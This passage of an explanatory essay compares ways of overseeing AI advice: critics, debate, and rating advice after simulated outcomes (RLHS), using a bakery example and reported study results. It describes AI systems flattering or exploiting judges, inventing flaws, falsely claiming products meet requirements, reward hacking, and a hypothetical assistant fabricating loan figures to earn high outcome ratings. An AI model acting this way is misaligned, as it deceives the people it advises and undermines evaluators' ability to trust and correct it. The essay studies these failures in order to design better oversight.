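A critic that depends on the bakery owner's approval has the same incentive as the assistant it criticizes. Suppose she is proud of her forecast and already thinks her flour supplier is cheating her. The critic could earn high ratings by attacking the flour bill and leaving the forecast alone. She would feel she had received tough, independent advice and might trust the plan more than before.

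The experiments by Elasky and Carro and their colleagues can't show whether this would happen, because they used existing models without training them to win over the judge. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies that did train debaters, both cited by Carro and colleagues. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's ratings. Debate can evidently make exploits less common without removing them, but neither study settles whether a critic would learn to flatter a person.

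Critics can also report flaws that don't exist. Elasky and colleagues summarize earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes invented problems. A developer who rewards a critic whenever the evaluator accepts its objection may get objections that only sound plausible. It would be safer to reward the critic only when somebody confirms the flaw, for instance by finding the deposit in the draft lease.

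In a debate, each debater has a reason to point out the other's flattery, unless the judge resents the correction. If she does, both debaters may do better by flattering her. They might also exploit weaknesses other than vanity. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment on four of these: giving too much weight to the first thing one hears, being impressed by jargon, overlooking fallacies and preferring longer arguments.

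### Rating advice after seeing what it leads to

Evaluators can also learn how good a piece of advice was by seeing its consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and might hurt people, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use simulated consequences in *RLHS*. A user talks to an assistant and makes a decision. A language model then simulates what happens next, and the evaluator rates the assistant after seeing that outcome.

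Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

- foresight value = E[U], averaged over the circumstances the person believes they are in after the conversation
- hindsight value = E[U], averaged over the circumstances a separate model considers likely

U is how well things turn out for the person. The assistant can affect what the person decides to do under both the foresight value and the simulation. It can raise the foresight value just by making the person too optimistic. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the assistant can't create them by describing things more attractively, because the simulation doesn't take its facts from the assistant's reply. For example, if the simulation leaves out the landlord's demand for a deposit, the glowing review will still score too well, but the assistant gains nothing by hiding the deposit more cleverly.

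The researchers tested the method on shopping advice, restaurant recommendations and course choices. They trained small Llama models with another language model playing the user, the evaluator and the simulator. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. The model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the model trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

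Two hundred people then shopped with one assistant or the other and rated it from 1 to 5 when they made their decision. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Assistant trained on | First rating | Second rating | Utility | Regret rate |
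|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

At the time of the decision, customers were about equally happy with both assistants. A developer who looked only at the first rating would have had no reason to avoid the assistant that left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

The benefit for flattery in general was much smaller. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight 0.667. Neither trained model had practiced on that kind of question, so any improvement is encouraging, but most of the sycophancy remained. Outcomes in a shop are also clear, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, but if an assistant overpraises a poem that its author never shows to anyone, a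 simulation may reveal no harm. People in the experiment who bought nothing also learned nothing further, so this kind of feedback may miss advice that wrongly discourages a good purchase.

### Hindsight against foresight

Farquhar and colleagues agree that Liang's method targets sycophancy, but they worry that it might reward multi-step exploits, as simulated outcomes did in their loan experiment. They think it will be safer to train highly capable models on foresight and to address flattery through better oversight, such as debate.

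One argument for rating an action after seeing its outcome is that an evaluator who has to forecast the outcome gets much of her information from the assistant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that letting an agent explain its action before the rating can make single-step exploits more likely. Rating outcomes also lets people reward successes they couldn't have planned, as when a developer rewards a model for curing a disease without knowing how to cure it.

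Hindsight can also mislead an evaluator, because if she doesn't know how a model got a result, she may reward a method she would have rejected. Liang's shopping assistant had little opportunity to use such a method, since it could get a good outcome only by leading the customer to a suitable product at a low price, which is what she wanted. The loan model, however, could get a good outcome by passing on forbidden information, and the evaluator saw only a profitable decision. Hindsight is therefore safest when the assistant can influence the result only through its advice and the measured result leaves out nothing important. Liang and colleagues say that more complex, multi-stage situations will need simulations that adapt to the context.

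Suppose the assistant in the bakery example can also prepare a bank loan application that quietly inflates the shop's takings. The owner can see that the application asks for a surprisingly large loan, but not why the bank would agree to it. The ratings are again invented.

| What the assistant does | Her rating beforehand | Her rating after the simulated outcome | The lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
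| Gives a frank review | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Gives a glowing review | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Inflates the takings | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The glowing review gets the best rating if the owner rates before seeing the outcome, but the fraud does if the owner rates afterward. The frank review would come out ahead if the owner rated first and the outcome could then lower the rating but not raise it. Neither paper tests such a rule. The assistant would still gain by hiding bad results, and a brilliant plan that the owner didn't understand would keep its low rating even after it had worked.

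Developers could instead use hindsight to educate the evaluator. If the owner saw how earlier plans without a deposit had turned out, she would learn to look for one. She could then use what she had learned about leases to rate the next review before anyone acted on it, so that plan's outcome would play no part in the rating. Training a reward model on hindsight ratings is riskier, because the model might learn to recognize plans that score well without learning why they do. It could then approve of the inflated takings in advance, much as a prediction market might.

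A critic could also examine how a simulated success came about and tell the owner before she gives her rating. She would reject the loan application if she learned that the assistant had made up the figures. But the critic would have to discover this from the assistant's work, which is the informed oversight problem again, and it would need a reason to tell her even though she was hoping for the loan.
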